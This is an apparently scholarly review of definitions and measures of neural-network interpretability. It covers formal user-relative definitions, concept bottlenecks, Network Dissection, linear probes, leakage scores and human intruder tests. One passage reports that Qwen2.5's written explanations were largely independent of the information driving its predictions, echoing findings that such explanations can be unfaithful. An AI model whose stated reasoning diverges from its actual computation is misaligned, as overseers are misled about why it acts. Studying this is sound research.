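
Barbiero and colleagues accept that in principle every function is interpretable, since one "only" needs a suitable τ and h. This seems fatal to the definition. For any knee network, we can translate each X-ray as "an X-ray that the network calls severe" or "an X-ray that the network doesn't call severe", and the user can infer the verdict by repeating it. Both routes always agree, but the user learns nothing because the translation already contains the verdict.

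*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem also affects a stricter test called causal abstraction. Under this test, a network carries out an algorithm if some map connects the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, and changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

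They also found such maps in practice. One task was to identify the recipient in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The algorithm they tested matched the effects of changes inside language models with 100% accuracy, even though the models were untrained and had random weights. The maps could be simpler for models that had trained for longer, so a map's complexity is evidence about the model.

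Restricting the maps to linear functions removes the problem but assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers have criticised the restriction for allowing too much and excluding too much.

Semantic interpretability adds the restriction that a translation may use only words the user already has, and only for the cases to which she would apply them. For a radiologist, this rules out the trivial translation, because "an X-ray that the network calls severe" isn't a term of radiology. The restriction gives the definition content, but only by relying on facts about the user that were settled before anyone looked at the model.

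Agreement in outputs can't replace those facts. In another example from the 2025 paper, a model has variables named *nulla* ("zero") and *unum* ("one"). For a picture of a zero, *unum* is on and *nulla* is off, and the model correctly returns "even". Someone who translates *unum* as "zero" and *nulla* as "one" will find that both routes always agree, even though this translation swaps the words' Latin meanings. Only examples that the user has labeled can show which translation is right.

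Even when the words are correct, a user who can predict the model's output may not understand the model. A radiologist, for example, might predict its grade by grading the X-ray herself. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) therefore call prediction "essential (but not enough)" in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They keep inference equivariance and add three conditions: the model must discard input details that don't matter to the task, its concepts must mean what the user's concepts mean, and its rule must belong to a family that the user can reason about.

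They illustrate the last condition with a model that tends to answer yes when exactly one of two facts is true. A student who thinks only in weighted sums can't reproduce this rule. In any weighted sum, the scores for "only the first" and "only the second" add up to the same total as the scores for "neither" and "both", so the first pair can't both be high while the second pair are both low. A researcher who can also use a term that applies only when both facts are true can reproduce it easily. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

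### The Standard Interpretable Model

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the definition around a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of scoring how far each word applies to an object, and limited time to reason. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three conditions.

The first is concept alignment. For any two objects z and z′ and any word in her vocabulary,

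if user's score(z′) > user's score(z), then model's score(z′) > model's score(z)

If a person considers one apple larger than another, the model's "size" score must also be higher for that apple. How much higher doesn't matter, because people's scales are arbitrary. This resembles Marconato and colleagues' requirement that a named variable should rise steadily with its concept.

The second condition is that the output depends on the shared concepts alone. Writing c(z) for the list of concept scores and f(z) for the output,

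if c(z′) = c(z), then f(z′) = f(z)

Turning an apple upside down does not change its size or roundness. If those are the only shared concepts, turning it must not change the model's answer either.

The third condition concerns the form of the reasoning. Barbiero and colleagues describe a family of rules by the transformations that leave its members unchanged. For a user who reasons in straight lines, the condition is

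f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] for every step δ

The output at any point must equal the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side. The rule f(c) = c meets this condition, but f(c) = c² does not, since at c = 3 with a step of 1 the average is (16 + 4) / 2 = 10 and the output is 9. Other users would have other families of rules, such as those that stay constant between fixed boundaries.

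A false explanation can satisfy all three conditions. Suppose the earlier model, which scores triangles 0.99 on the left of a picture and 0.97 on the right, scores everything else 0.01 and answers "positive" only above 0.98. Barbiero and colleagues say that, for yes-or-no concepts, alignment requires every object the word applies to to score above every object it doesn't apply to, and this model meets that requirement. Its output depends only on the "triangle" score, through a single threshold. But the explanation "positive, because it is a triangle" is false, since the model classifies triangles on the right as negative.

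Inference equivariance excludes this model if the user's own concept of "triangle" is yes or no, because both scores then translate as "triangle" and no single inference from "triangle" can match both outputs. In this respect, the later definition is weaker than the earlier one. Rounding the score to yes or no would solve the problem here, because alignment would then require the model's answers to match the user's exactly.

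### Measuring how far the output depends on the concepts

To measure violations of the second condition, Barbiero and colleagues compare gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a quantity changes fastest as the model's representation changes. If the output depends only on the concepts, its gradient must be a combination of the concepts' gradients. The measure is

violation = 1 − ‖Q_cᵀ Q_f‖² / r

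where the columns of Q_c are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the concept gradients, Q_f does the same for the output gradients, r is the number of columns in Q_f, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. A violation of 0 means that the concepts account for every local change in the output, and 1 means that they account for none.

Suppose the representation has two numbers, one concept has the gradient (1, 0), and the output has the gradient (3, 4):

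1. The output gradient has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8).
2. Its product with the concept direction is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.
3. The violation is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

The output changes partly in a direction in which the concept stays the same. Adding a second concept with the gradient (0, 1) reduces the violation to 0, whatever that concept means. Any two non-parallel directions would have the same effect, and *k* random directions in *n* dimensions cover a share of *k*/*n* on average. A low violation is therefore impressive only if there are far fewer concepts than dimensions.

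Barbiero and colleagues tested the conditions on small artificial problems with three networks: an ordinary one, one penalized for violations during training, and one built to satisfy the condition being tested. The ordinary network matched the given concept scores most closely but put the most pairs in the wrong order. When violations of the second condition were penalized at one point, the network satisfied the condition only near that point, whereas the network built to satisfy it did so everywhere.

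*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) had objected that the earlier, four-part version doesn't explain how a violated condition leads to a practical failure. The measurements partly answer this objection. The paper also warned of a streetlight effect, in which researchers overlook structure that influences the model but doesn't fit human concepts. A high violation shows that such structure exists but doesn't identify it.

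### Redness, written reasoning and Steerling-8B

To test whether automatic concept labels preserve order, Barbiero and colleagues made increasingly red copies of one picture of a handwritten digit. They scored the copies with CLIP by comparing each image with the word "red". They also showed pairs of copies to two other models that process images and text, Moondream2 and a Qwen model, asked which copy was redder, and took the majority of three answers.

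The three models disagreed in most cases, and their answers differed substantially from the true order. Moondream2 and Qwen sometimes gave a different answer when two pictures swapped places, so their answers didn't form a consistent ranking.

Moondream2 made the most errors, but its internal representation contained the right information. Barbiero and colleagues made reference pictures ordered by redness, matched each test picture to the nearest one in that representation, and recovered the order perfectly. This repair is easy for redness because a program can produce the reference pictures, but for "sclerosis" a radiologist would first have to put real X-rays in order.

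They also applied the dependence measure to written reasoning, the text that a language model produces before or alongside an answer. They repeatedly asked Qwen2.5 for a prediction and an explanation, and treated the explanation as the concepts. The violation was consistently above 0.8. They conclude that the information used to predict the next word is largely independent of the information in the explanation. This agrees with earlier findings that such explanations can be unfaithful. But a short text can span only a few of a large model's dimensions, which raises the violation whether or not the explanation is faithful. A comparison with unrelated text of the same length would show how large this effect is.

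Their largest test case was Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built it so that the score of each possible next word is a sum:

score = Σ contributions of the concepts + residual

The model has about 33,000 supervised concepts. Madsen and colleagues obtained them by extracting hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merging the tags, and training a program to label more than a trillion words and word fragments. The model also has about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which it learned without labels.

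Barbiero and colleagues counted how many supervised concepts they needed to account for the model's output. The violation fell below 0.1 when they used roughly the 500 most active concepts, about 1.5% of the total. When they switched off all but the top 16, the output depended on exactly those 16, but the model predicted text less well.

The reported values seem to be square roots of the measure as defined. With 16 active concepts, of which the analyst counts K, the formula gives 1 − K/16, while the reported curve follows √(1 − K/16). On that scale the worked example would score 0.8, and a value of 0.1 means that the concepts miss only about 1% of the local change. Barbiero and colleagues excluded the discovered concepts from the computation, so the result shows only how few supervised concepts matter within the supervised part of the model, not how much an ordinary output depends on them.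 As they point out, 500 concepts are also too many for a person to inspect.

### Residuals that leave the concepts alone

Barbiero and colleagues propose two requirements to stop a residual from interfering with the named concepts. In the simplest case the output is

f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)

where F is the part that uses concepts and r is the residual.

Isolation requires that the residual not influence how F learns. If the two parts train together, the residual may pick up an easy cue, such as an apple's texture, and F may then stop learning from roundness and size. To prevent this, the developer trains F to do the task alone and trains the residual only to correct what F gets wrong. Switching off the residual then leaves the same F as training without a residual would have produced.

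Consistency requires that correcting a concept have the same effect with the residual as without it:

f(c′, z) − f(c, z) = F(c′) − F(c)

If setting "round" to zero lowers the score for "apple" by 0.5 in F, it must lower it by 0.5 in the full model.

Barbiero and colleagues trained five small language models on simple children's stories and compared them. Four of the models used 623 automatically extracted concepts. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better, and how much changing a concept affects the next word on average.

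| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no concepts | 4.21 | lowest | – |
| Concepts only | 4.92 | more than ten times the ordinary model's | the reference |
| Concepts and unrestricted residual | 9.78 | within a small factor of the ordinary model's | about a third of the reference |
| Steerling-like | 6.07 | within a small factor of the ordinary model's | the weakest |
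| Concepts and isolated, consistent residual | 6.02 | lowest of the four with concepts | about two-thirds of the reference |

With the isolated residual, changing a concept had the same effect whether the residual was on or off, as consistency requires. Setting a group of concepts to 1 instead of 0 more than doubled the probability of the words associated with the group, in both this model and the one with concepts only. The Steerling-like model also responded strongly to this test, so its low average effect doesn't mean that users can't steer it. All four models with concepts recognised the concepts accurately.

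These results are good evidence that a residual need not weaken the named concepts, but weaker evidence about readability. Barbiero and colleagues count all four models as satisfying the third condition because the step from concepts to words is linear. But with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 words and word fragments, that step has about 1.2 million weights. A user with limited time could not follow them all, although she might follow the few largest contributions to one word.

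### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability can coexist in one model, and that the trade-off between them is "an artefact of model design". They also say that their language models match ordinary ones, but they report that residuals close only most of the gap and that the best of these models has 43% more parameters than the ordinary one.

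The larger difficulty is that the accurate model and the interpretable model are different functions. In the gradient example, suppose the concept is the first number in the representation, F is 3 times the concept, and the residual is 4 times the second number. F has the gradient (3, 0) and a violation of 0, while the full model has the gradient (3, 4) and a violation of 0.64. Even if the residual is isolated and consistent, the full output can still change when the concept doesn't. In the language experiment, the model met the second condition once the residual was switched off, but its perplexity was then about as high as the concepts-only model's.

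The paper itself contains the reason, in an inequality:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

Here Y is the correct answer, Ŷ is the best prediction that a permitted rule can make from the concepts C, and Z is the full representation. Each condition can only remove information. A design that depends on the concepts alone cannot use anything they leave out, even if the task requires it. When they leave out nothing the task requires, as was nearly true for Koh and colleagues' knee grades, the restriction may not reduce accuracy. The trade-off therefore depends on the vocabulary and the task. The design can still affect whether adding a residual also damages the part that uses concepts, and Barbiero and colleagues have made an improvement there.

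A larger vocabulary should narrow the gap, and Steerling-8B is the most ambitious attempt at one. Madsen and colleagues found that adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and that the loss didn't grow as they increased computing power a thousandfold. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In its announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the developer Guide Labs reports that more than 84% of the contributions to the output come from concepts, and that removing the residual made little difference on several benchmarks. But the 84% figure includes discovered concepts, which no one had named beforehand and which may contribute much of what an unnamed residual contributes in the smaller models.

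### When part of the reason has no name

Suppose a model calls a knee severe when its total score is above 0. For one knee, the named signs sum to −1 and the residual adds 3, for a total of 2. Marked narrowing contributed +1 to the named signs' sum. It is then true that narrowing raised the score by 1, and by consistency the radiologist can rely on this to predict what would happen if she corrected the narrowing. But it is misleading to say that the knee is severe because of narrowing, since the model would have called it not severe from the named signs alone.

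For another patient, the named signs might give 2 and the residual 0.5. The signs alone are enough for this grade, so an explanation that cites them covers the decision but not the exact score. The same model can therefore make decisions that are expressed in concepts for some patients and not for others. A developer who has isolated the residual can report each patient's grade with and without it, which would show the radiologist when the named signs are insufficient.

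Madsen and colleagues include a similar idea in their definition of an interpretable model. The named variables must take part in the computation, changing them must have the predicted effect, and the changes allowed must be of a kind that training prepared the model for. People must also be able to describe each variable accurately, and the variables must account for at least a chosen fraction of the output, with the rest reported. A model with concept leakage, as when a "sports" variable also encodes gender, fails the requirement of accurate description but can still meet the first three.

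Requiring named concepts to account for a chosen fraction of a decision is more realistic than requiring them to account for all of it, but an average fraction can hide decisions that the unnamed residual determines. For example, if the concepts favour one answer by 0.1 and the residual favours another by 0.2, the residual decides the outcome even though it is small. The fraction should therefore be reported for each decision, which is possible in Steerling-8B because it sums the contributions of the concepts and the residual.

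### What the definitions assume about the user

| | Inference equivariance (2025) | Standard Interpretable Model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The user has | words and a way to draw conclusions from them | words, a score for each word, and a family of rules she can follow |
| A word matches if | it applies to the same objects | it puts objects in the same order |
| The user must reach the model's conclusions | yes | not directly |
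| She may be unable to follow a long rule | not part of the definition | part of the third condition |

The 2025 definition leaves unclear whether h is what the user currently believes or any rule she could learn. Suppose a model grades knees by sclerosis alone. A radiologist would grade many of them differently, so if h is what she currently believes, the model isn't interpretable to her. On this reading, no model she thinks is wrong could be interpretable to her. Barbiero and colleagues' wording avoids this problem because it requires only that some rule she could learn match the model. She could easily learn "severe if there is sclerosis", even if she disagrees with it.

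According to Barbiero and colleagues, once the premises about the user are fixed, a model's degree of interpretability is a formal property that can be determined without a user study. User studies are for choosing the premises, deciding how to present the results, and testing claims that a person can predict what the model will do in new cases.

This division is sound for properties that a developer can prove without asking radiologists, such as that a model's output depends only on ten named scores or that its rule is linear. But the first condition depends on the user's own scores, which only she can supply, and the third depends on which rules she can follow. None of the experiments measured either. A program set the redness of the digits, an automatic procedure supplied the 623 concepts, and Barbiero and colleagues assumed that a user could follow a linear rule of any length.

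Real users may not satisfy the premises. If a radiologist judges knee A narrower than B, B narrower than C, and C narrower than A, no score can preserve her order, so every model fails the first condition. The pairwise test that Moondream2 failed would also work on her. She would see the same two X-rays twice, with their positions swapped the second time.

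## Measuring concepts against labelled data

A radiologist can compare only a few X-rays for a test, so researchers usually measure concepts with images that people have already labeled. A program compares the labels with the model's internal variables, or units. This makes it easy to check thousands of units, but every measure of this kind misses certain faults.

### Overlap between a unit and a labeled region

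Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each unit of an image network as a possible detector for 1,197 concepts. They took the concepts from Broden, a collection they had merged from several older ones, in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. The method has four steps:

1. Run all the pictures through the network and record how active the unit is at each position.
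2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and count it as "on" wherever it exceeds that level.
3. Enlarge this map to the size of the picture, lay it over the region labeled with a concept, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) across all pictures:

   IoU = (pixels where the unit is on and the label applies) / (pixels where at least one of the two is true)

4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

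Suppose the unit is on at 5,000 pixels, the label "car" covers 20,000, and 3,000 pixels are in both groups. The IoU is 3,000 / (5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000) ≈ 0.14, so "car" is a match.

MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* reports that 99 of the 256 units (39%) in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained to recognise places, matched a concept. The best match, for "car", had an IoU of 0.19, and only 17 units reached 0.10. The share of matched units can be misleading by itself. MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes a snapshot from early in training that has nearly as many matched units but about half as many concepts, with ten units matching "grass". Bau and colleagues therefore compare networks by the number of distinct concepts.

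Freiesleben considers these overlaps unimpressive and the cutoff of 0.04 unexplained. The low values are partly a result of the method. In the example, even a unit active only inside cars could not exceed 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25, and for a label covering a tenth of all pixels the limit is 0.05. Freiesleben also writes that only a small fraction of units in ResNet, a larger network, match any concept. But Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted 774 object detectors in a ResNet trained on places, more than a third of the layer's 2,048 units. His objection to the cutoff is still a good one. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cutoff did not change how networks ranked. This supports using the method to compare networks, but not to conclude that a particular unit means "car".

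They also asked people to check the names. Raters saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. For units in the last layer that people had found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the program's names and 91% of names that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks the results down by type of concept. In the last layer, the gap was widest for textures, where raters accepted 39% of the program's names and 96% of the human ones. For example, the program called one unit "chequered" that people had called "windows".

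IoU can't detect a concept that the network spreads over many units. Bau and colleagues showed this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%, although the rotated representation contains the same information and supports the same classifications. Single units in this network are therefore better places to look for concepts than random directions, but a low score doesn't show that the network lacks a concept. IoU also can't detect a concept that isn't labelled in Broden.

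A high IoU also doesn't show that the network uses the unit. Bau and colleagues (2020) found some evidence of a connection, since units that mattered to more classes tended to have higher IoU. Their study replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, whose average IoU for objects was only 23.4%. The airplane unit had an IoU of 9.0% against these outlines, even though it distinguished airplanes from other objects fairly well.

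### Names from image–text and language models

Outlines are slow to draw, and they limit the names for units to a fixed list. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) instead uses CLIP with a word list of any length. It gives each unit the word whose CLIP scores across the pictures best match the unit's activity. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, which uses language models to write a description of each unit.

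These methods can name the same unit at different levels of generality. For one unit in a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect produced "chevrolet", Network Dissection "car", and MILAN "vehicles". To choose between such names, researchers often measure their similarity to descriptions written by people, but the result depends on the measure. On one measure, Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.78, MILAN 0.77 and CLIP-Dissect 0.74. Another measure reversed the order, with CLIP-Dissect at 0.20, MILAN at 0.14 and Describe-and-Dissect at 0.11.

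*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two checks on the scores themselves. The missing-labels test removes some of a concept's labels, and the extra-labels test adds labels where the concept is absent. A useful score should fall in both cases. The table applies the tests to the "car" unit from the earlier example:

| Labels | IoU | Share of the unit's pixels labeled "car" | Share of "car" pixels where the unit is on | Accuracy over all pixels |
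|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | 60% | 15% | 98.1% |
| Half removed at random | 0.11 | 30% | 15% | 98.8% |
| As many wrong ones added at random | 0.07 | 61% | 8% | 96.1% |

Only IoU falls clearly both when half the car labels are removed and when extra labels are added. Accuracy rises when half the labels are removed, because the unit is inactive at most car pixels and fewer of those pixels then count as errors. Removing labels resembles choosing a name that is too narrow, and adding them resembles choosing one that is too broad. The share of the unit's active pixels that fall inside the label gives no reason, on its own, to prefer "car" to "vehicles", because the broader label still contains every pixel that the narrower one did.

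Sometimes no single name is right. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes units as weighted sums of concepts, and gives one unit in ResNet-50 as

2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal + 0.44

A user who knew this unit only as "lemur" would not expect it to respond to a drink.

### Why an accurate probe may not detect its concept

Researchers look for a concept across many units by training a probe, a linear classifier that detects the concept from the whole representation. TCAV gets its concept directions this way. Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy, the share of new pictures it classifies correctly.

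Suppose 90 of 100 pictures of horses show a pasture, and so do 20 of 100 pictures without horses. A probe that detects only pastures correctly classifies 90 pictures in the first group and 80 in the second, so its accuracy as a horse detector is 85% even though it doesn't respond to horses.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how serious this problem is in practice. They used a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden, and did the following for each object:

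1. They trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it.
2. They ran this probe on more pictures without the object until they had 50 that it wrongly accepted.
3. They trained a second probe to separate those 50 mistakes from other pictures without the object.
4. They tested both probes on 100 new pictures with the object and 100 without it.

The second probe's training pictures contained no labeled examples of the object, yet its average accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The two probes' directions had a similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

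Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the concept. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the pictures that a horse probe wrongly accepts may show cows, and the second probe could then have learned about legs and hides instead of pastures. Some of the pictures may even contain unlabeled horses. Still, the result shows that an accuracy of around 80% is weak evidence that a probe has found its concept. The paper's visualizations are more direct evidence that probes rely on backgrounds. Probes for "building", for example, often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect whether sky was there.

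### Three measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to use alongside ordinary accuracy. "Hard accuracy" is accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds they replaced with random pictures that don't contain the object. For example, a probe that relies on pastures to detect horses should fail when the background is a kitchen.

The segmentation score is the share of a probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline, averaged over pictures:

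score = positive contributions inside the outline / all positive contributions

If the horse contributes 2 to the probe's output and the grass contributes 6, the score is 2 / 8 = 0.25.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Ordinary, same weights at every position | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Trained to match object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
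| Trained to match outlines, same weights at every position | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

With random backgrounds, the ordinary probe barely beat the 0.5 expected from guessing. Part of the drop may instead be because an object pasted into an unrelated scene looks unnatural, and the network had not trained on such pictures. The probes that learned from outlines lost less accuracy, but their accuracy was lower to begin with.

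Hard accuracy can't detect reliance on something that moves with the object, such as a saddle inside the horse's outline. The segmentation score has a similar weakness. Probes trained on outlines for the concept "car" tended to respond to shiny metal, which is mostly inside the car's outline. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the objects are, because a probe that drew evidence evenly from the whole picture would get a score equal to the object's share of the area.

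The third measure, augmentation robustness, tests whether the probe's output stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as flipping the picture. If the change moves the representation by Δz, and v is the probe's direction with length 1, then

robustness = 1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

averaged over pictures. For Δz = (3, 4) and v = (0, 1), the robustness is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. All the probes scored between 0.908 and 0.998, which seems excellent. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any direction is nearly at right angles to a given change. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions would score about 0.99 without detecting anything. The measure can expose an unstable probe but can't show that a stable one is meaningful.

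The probes partly captured their concepts. Moving the representation in the "dog" direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, and its scores for most other classes close to 50% of the time. But no probe was fully aligned, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that full alignment may be impossible for concepts that the network doesn't represent as directions.

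### Leakage and impurity scores

The simplest measure of concept leakage in a bottleneck model compares what a concept's score and its true label each tell about the output:

leakage = I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)

Here ĉ is the model's score for a concept, c is the true label, Y is the correct output, and I measures shared information in bits. Suppose half of the knees with a bone spur are severe, and so are half of those without one. The spur label then carries no information about severity, so I(c; Y) = 0. A model scores knees with spurs 0.99 if they are severe and 0.97 if they aren't. It scores knees without spurs 0.03 if they are severe and 0.01 if they aren't. Every score rounds to the correct spur label, but anyone who sees the exact score can also tell whether the knee is severe, so I(ĉ; Y) = 1 and the leakage is 1 bit.

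A result of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because gains and losses can cancel. For example, if real spurs are informative about severity, a noisy spur score might lose 0.3 bits of that information and gain 0.3 bits from a technician's marker, making the difference zero.

Impurity scores apply the same idea to other concepts. For *k* concepts, the oracle impurity score is

impurity = 2 ‖A − B‖ / k

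Each entry of A measures how well the model's score for one concept predicts the label of another (or of the same one), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. B contains the same measurements with true labels in place of the model's scores, to allow for concepts that really do occur together. The bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose true spur labels predict narrowing at 0.7, the model's spur score predicts it at 0.9, and the figures for predicting spurs from narrowing are the same. If each score also predicts its own label perfectly, impurity is 2 × √(0.2² + 0.2²) / 2 ≈ 0.28.

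An impurity score covers only labelled concepts. In Marconato and colleagues' dSprites test, for example, it could not have detected the leaked position without position labels. It can also miss information that is present only in a combination of concept scores, because it examines them one at a time.

### Comparing a model's categories with a taxonomy

People's concepts are also related to one another, since a German shepherd is a kind of shepherd dog and a shepherd dog is a kind of dog. Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, test whether a classifier groups its classes in the same way as WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They link units whose activity rises and falls together, use these links to place the classes in a space, and cluster them into a tree. A program then gives branches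 the WordNet categories that fit them best. The agreement between the two trees, which they call "semantic adequacy", is

F = 2 × shared links / (links in WordNet + links in the model's tree)

Suppose WordNet has German shepherd → shepherd dog → dog → animal, and the model's tree has German shepherd → dog → animal. WordNet has three links, the model's tree has two, and they share only dog → animal, so F = 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4. If indirect links such as German shepherd → animal also count, WordNet has six links and the model's tree has three, all of which are also in WordNet, so F = 2 × 3 / 9 ≈ 0.67.

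On this second version, networks also trained to predict the higher categories scored significantly better than ordinary ones. Horta and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that adding outside knowledge in training makes models more interpretable. The evidence is fairly weak, because the training rewarded much the same thing that the score measures.

A correct tree doesn't show that the model groups classes for the right reasons. For example, it might put dog breeds together because people often photograph dogs on lawns. The tree also wouldn't reveal whether the names of two breeds in the same category had been swapped, because every link would stay in place. The cointension test for fuzzy rules has a very similar limitation.

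*Semantic Explanations of Predictions* (Lécué and Wu, 2018) uses an ontology to produce explanations rather than to score them. To explain a prediction about a patient, the method selects similar patients and patients near the class boundary, then describes them in the ontology's concepts. The explanation therefore uses the field's own terms, but a true description of similar patients may not describe what the classifier computed.

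### Annotators' labels and an expert's usage

All these measures treat an annotated dataset as a record of what the user means by each word. In Broden, a region that one source collection had labeled "left front cat leg" counts as "cat" and "leg", because Bau and colleagues dropped positional distinctions when they merged the labels. A vet looking for the cause of a limp needs to know which leg it is, so a unit that matched "leg" perfectly could still be of little use in an explanation to her.

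Ramaswamy and colleagues found that different concept datasets can produce different explanations of the same model. Barbiero and colleagues' redness test avoided this problem because a program had set the true order.

The ranking of two models can reverse depending on whether annotators or an expert labelled the data. Suppose annotators are told to mark every bony projection at the edge of the joint as a spur, and they mark spurs in 30 of 100 knees. A radiologist counts only definite spurs and finds them in 20 of those 30.

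| | Accuracy against annotators | Accuracy against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the annotators' usage | 100% | 90% |
| Model that copies the radiologist's usage | 90% | 100% |

A developer who has only the annotators' labels will choose the first model, because the second model's 10 differences from those labels will be recorded as errors. But when the first model cites a bone spur, the radiologist will disagree in 10 of 30 cases. The second model would have used the term exactly as she does.

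## Testing explanations on people

Experiments can test whether people recognise what the images labeled with a concept have in common, whether they give those images the same name as their colleagues would, whether they can use an explanation to predict the model's decisions, and whether they like the explanation. A radiologist who reads that a knee was graded severe because of a bone spur may like the explanation because it sounds like radiology, but predict the next knee's grade wrongly because the model responds to a technician's marker. Most experiments measure only one or two of these outcomes. Some also teach people new concepts during the session, which provides only indirect evidence about semantic interpretability because it requires concepts the user already has.

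### Finding the word that does not belong

A simple test of recognition comes from research on topic models. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) took five of the most probable words in a topic, added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and asked participants to find it. "Apple" is easy to find among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow" because the other five are animals. If the five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and they will be right about one time in six. The topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. Using this test, Chang and colleagues found that the topic model that predicted best was the hardest for people to make sense of.

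Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) applied the test to word vectors, using the words with the largest values on a single dimension. People found the intruder less than half the time with vectors from a standard method, and about nine times in ten with vectors whose values were mostly zero and never negative.

Participants get no training in this test, so they must rely on concepts they already have. But their success shows only that the grouped words have something in common. People would pick out "apple" as the odd one out just as easily whether the model had grouped the other words as animals or as mammals, and the test doesn't show whether any of the model's decisions depend on the group.

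*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used an image version of the intruder test. Its method takes many crops from images of one class, such as parachutes, and expresses the network's representation of each crop as a sum of a few shared directions. Each direction counts as a concept, and users see the crops in which it is strongest. Participants saw five crops from the same class and looked for the intruder, the one that showed a different concept from the rest. Machine learning experts found it 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the method split concepts into narrower ones, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, although only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant.

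When a test uses pictures, people can pass it by appearance alone, for example by choosing the one blue image crop among four green ones. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a study in which 72 participants looked for intruders, matched images to a concept, and also named concepts in one or two words or wrote "no pattern".

### Naming a concept consistently

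In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) tested recognition and description together. In their method, a language model lists visible attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program searches images for them. The method drops attributes that are too rare or cover too little of the object. For each remaining attribute, it computes a direction by averaging the representations of segments that show the attribute and subtracting the average for segments that show other concepts. It then maps where each concept appears in an image and calculates how much the concept contributes to the classification.

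Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx on 58 people, comparing it with ACE and MCD, two earlier methods that also find concepts automatically. Participants saw images with one concept highlighted, along with five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by ten typical samples. They chose the candidate that matched, said which candidates they could recognise, and described those in one or two words. The researchers converted the descriptions to word vectors and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical.

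| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people called recognisable | Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | Similarity of descriptions of different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on every measure. People matched MCD's concepts much less accurately than ACE's but were no less likely to call MCD's concepts recognisable, so asking people whether they recognise a concept is a poor substitute for testing whether they can.

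The similarity scores measure whether people agree with each other, not whether they agree with the model. If everyone wrote "beak" for a direction that ConEx had built from yellow beaks, they would agree perfectly even though they had all missed the colour. Word vectors also tend to place opposites such as "narrow" and "wide" close together, so some disagreements will score as agreement.

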